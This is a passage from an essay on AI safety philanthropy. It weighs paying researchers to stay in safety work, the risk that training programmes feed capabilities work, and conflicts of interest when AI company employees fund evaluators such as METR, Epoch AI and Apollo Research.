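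Paying people to stay avoids the legal problem. A funder could promise a former fellow $40,000 for each year they spend in independent safety work, up to three years. Some of the money would go to people who would have stayed anyway, and $40,000 is small compared with a frontier company's offer. The payment could still matter to someone who wants to stay but has student debt.

### How much loss to accept

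Programmes that expand the AI safety workforce will probably also train some people who go on to make AI more capable. Suppose that 1,500 people work on safety and 30,000 on capabilities. If a programme trains 100 people, of whom 80 go into safety and 20 into capabilities, the safety workforce grows by 5.3% and the capabilities workforce by less than 0.1%. Some of the 20 would have done capabilities work anyway.

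This argument counts everyone equally. If one of the 20 finds a much faster way to train models, that person may matter more than all the others. The effect of the 80 also depends on whether their research is useful and whether companies act on it.

The same problem affects funders that rely on a few great successes. EA Funds expects most of its early grants to achieve little or nothing and hopes that an occasional one will justify the rest. That works well when a failed grant only wastes money. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants of $50,000, and five of them each do $3 million of good. The fund has spent $5 million to do $15 million of good. If another five grantees make AI more dangerous, the fund breaks even when each does $2 million of harm, and loses if they do more. Nobody can measure these amounts precisely, but a funder that counts every failure as zero will take too many risks with people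 who could do serious damage.

### When AI company staff pay for the groups that assess their employers

Funders have their own incentives, which the new wealth of AI company employees is about to strengthen. EA Funds cites an estimate that AI fortunes could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended charitable giving. Much of this money would come from people who own shares in the companies that safety groups study. Transformer reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient Giving, has noted that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for groups that might review the company.

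A donor can influence a charity without demanding anything. Suppose a group with a budget of $10 million receives $4 million from employees of one company, and its director thinks publishing a harsh report about the company would carry a 25% chance of losing half of those donations. The report would then cost the group an expected $500,000 in lost donations. The director may sincerely conclude that a private conversation would be more constructive.

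Funders may also avoid critics whom their donors dislike. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests by not funding her organisation. The refusal alone doesn't show this, since a funder could think campaigning for a pause is a bad strategy. But applicants notice who gets money and may adjust their plans without being asked.

METR has tightened its rules on such donations. Barnes once said METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. In March 2026, METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and that in practice it had usually been stricter. By December, METR's *Why donate?* said it could not accept donations "made by or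 at the direction of" frontier company employees.

The new rule removes an obvious conflict of interest, but other connections to the companies remain. A former employee may own as many shares as a current one. METR receives money from pooled funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy, which Transformer expected to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving. If an employee gives to such a fund and its managers choose to support METR, the employee hasn't directed the gift. METR also makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models. It discloses this and could hardly test the models without access, but a company that disliked its findings could make the work harder.

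Epoch AI has continued to accept money from AI companies since March. Its funding page lists paid or joint work with OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026. The OpenAI work included an audit of data for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of mathematical ability. Epoch AI says it looks for projects it can publish, asks for full editorial independence and tries to charge at least as much as commercial consultants. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. Most of its income comes from donors, including about $48 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022.

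Disclosure has already failed once, in the case of FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the test's development and was the only AI company with access to it. In *What is Epoch?*, Epoch AI admits that it handled the disclosure of this funding badly and that OpenAI's special access reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models. Epoch promised to own its future tests and give companies equal access to them. This addresses the unfairness between companies, but they might all still prefer a test that makes AI look impressive.

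Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users, uses a third approach. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks companies to pay the market price for evaluations but refuses other grants or investments from them. Payment can't depend on the result, and staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on its evaluation. These rules are sensible, but Apollo still has a reason to keep its customers happy, as auditors do.

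METR's approach suits a group that judges whether a company's safety claims are true, because a suspicion of bias could make its verdict useless. Epoch AI's approach is easier to defend when it publishes data that others can check. But a company's score on a mathematics test can affect its reputation and share price, so the difference between the two groups is smaller than it looks. In March, Transformer found that several other safety groups, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, had no published policy on donations from frontier company employees.

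Refusing all of this money would be costly for a small group that has no other large donor. The group could reduce the donors' influence by asking for three years' money in advance, on terms that don't let them take it back, and by limiting how much it accepts from employees of any one company. If the $4 million in the earlier example had already arrived, a harsh report could endanger only the next grant.
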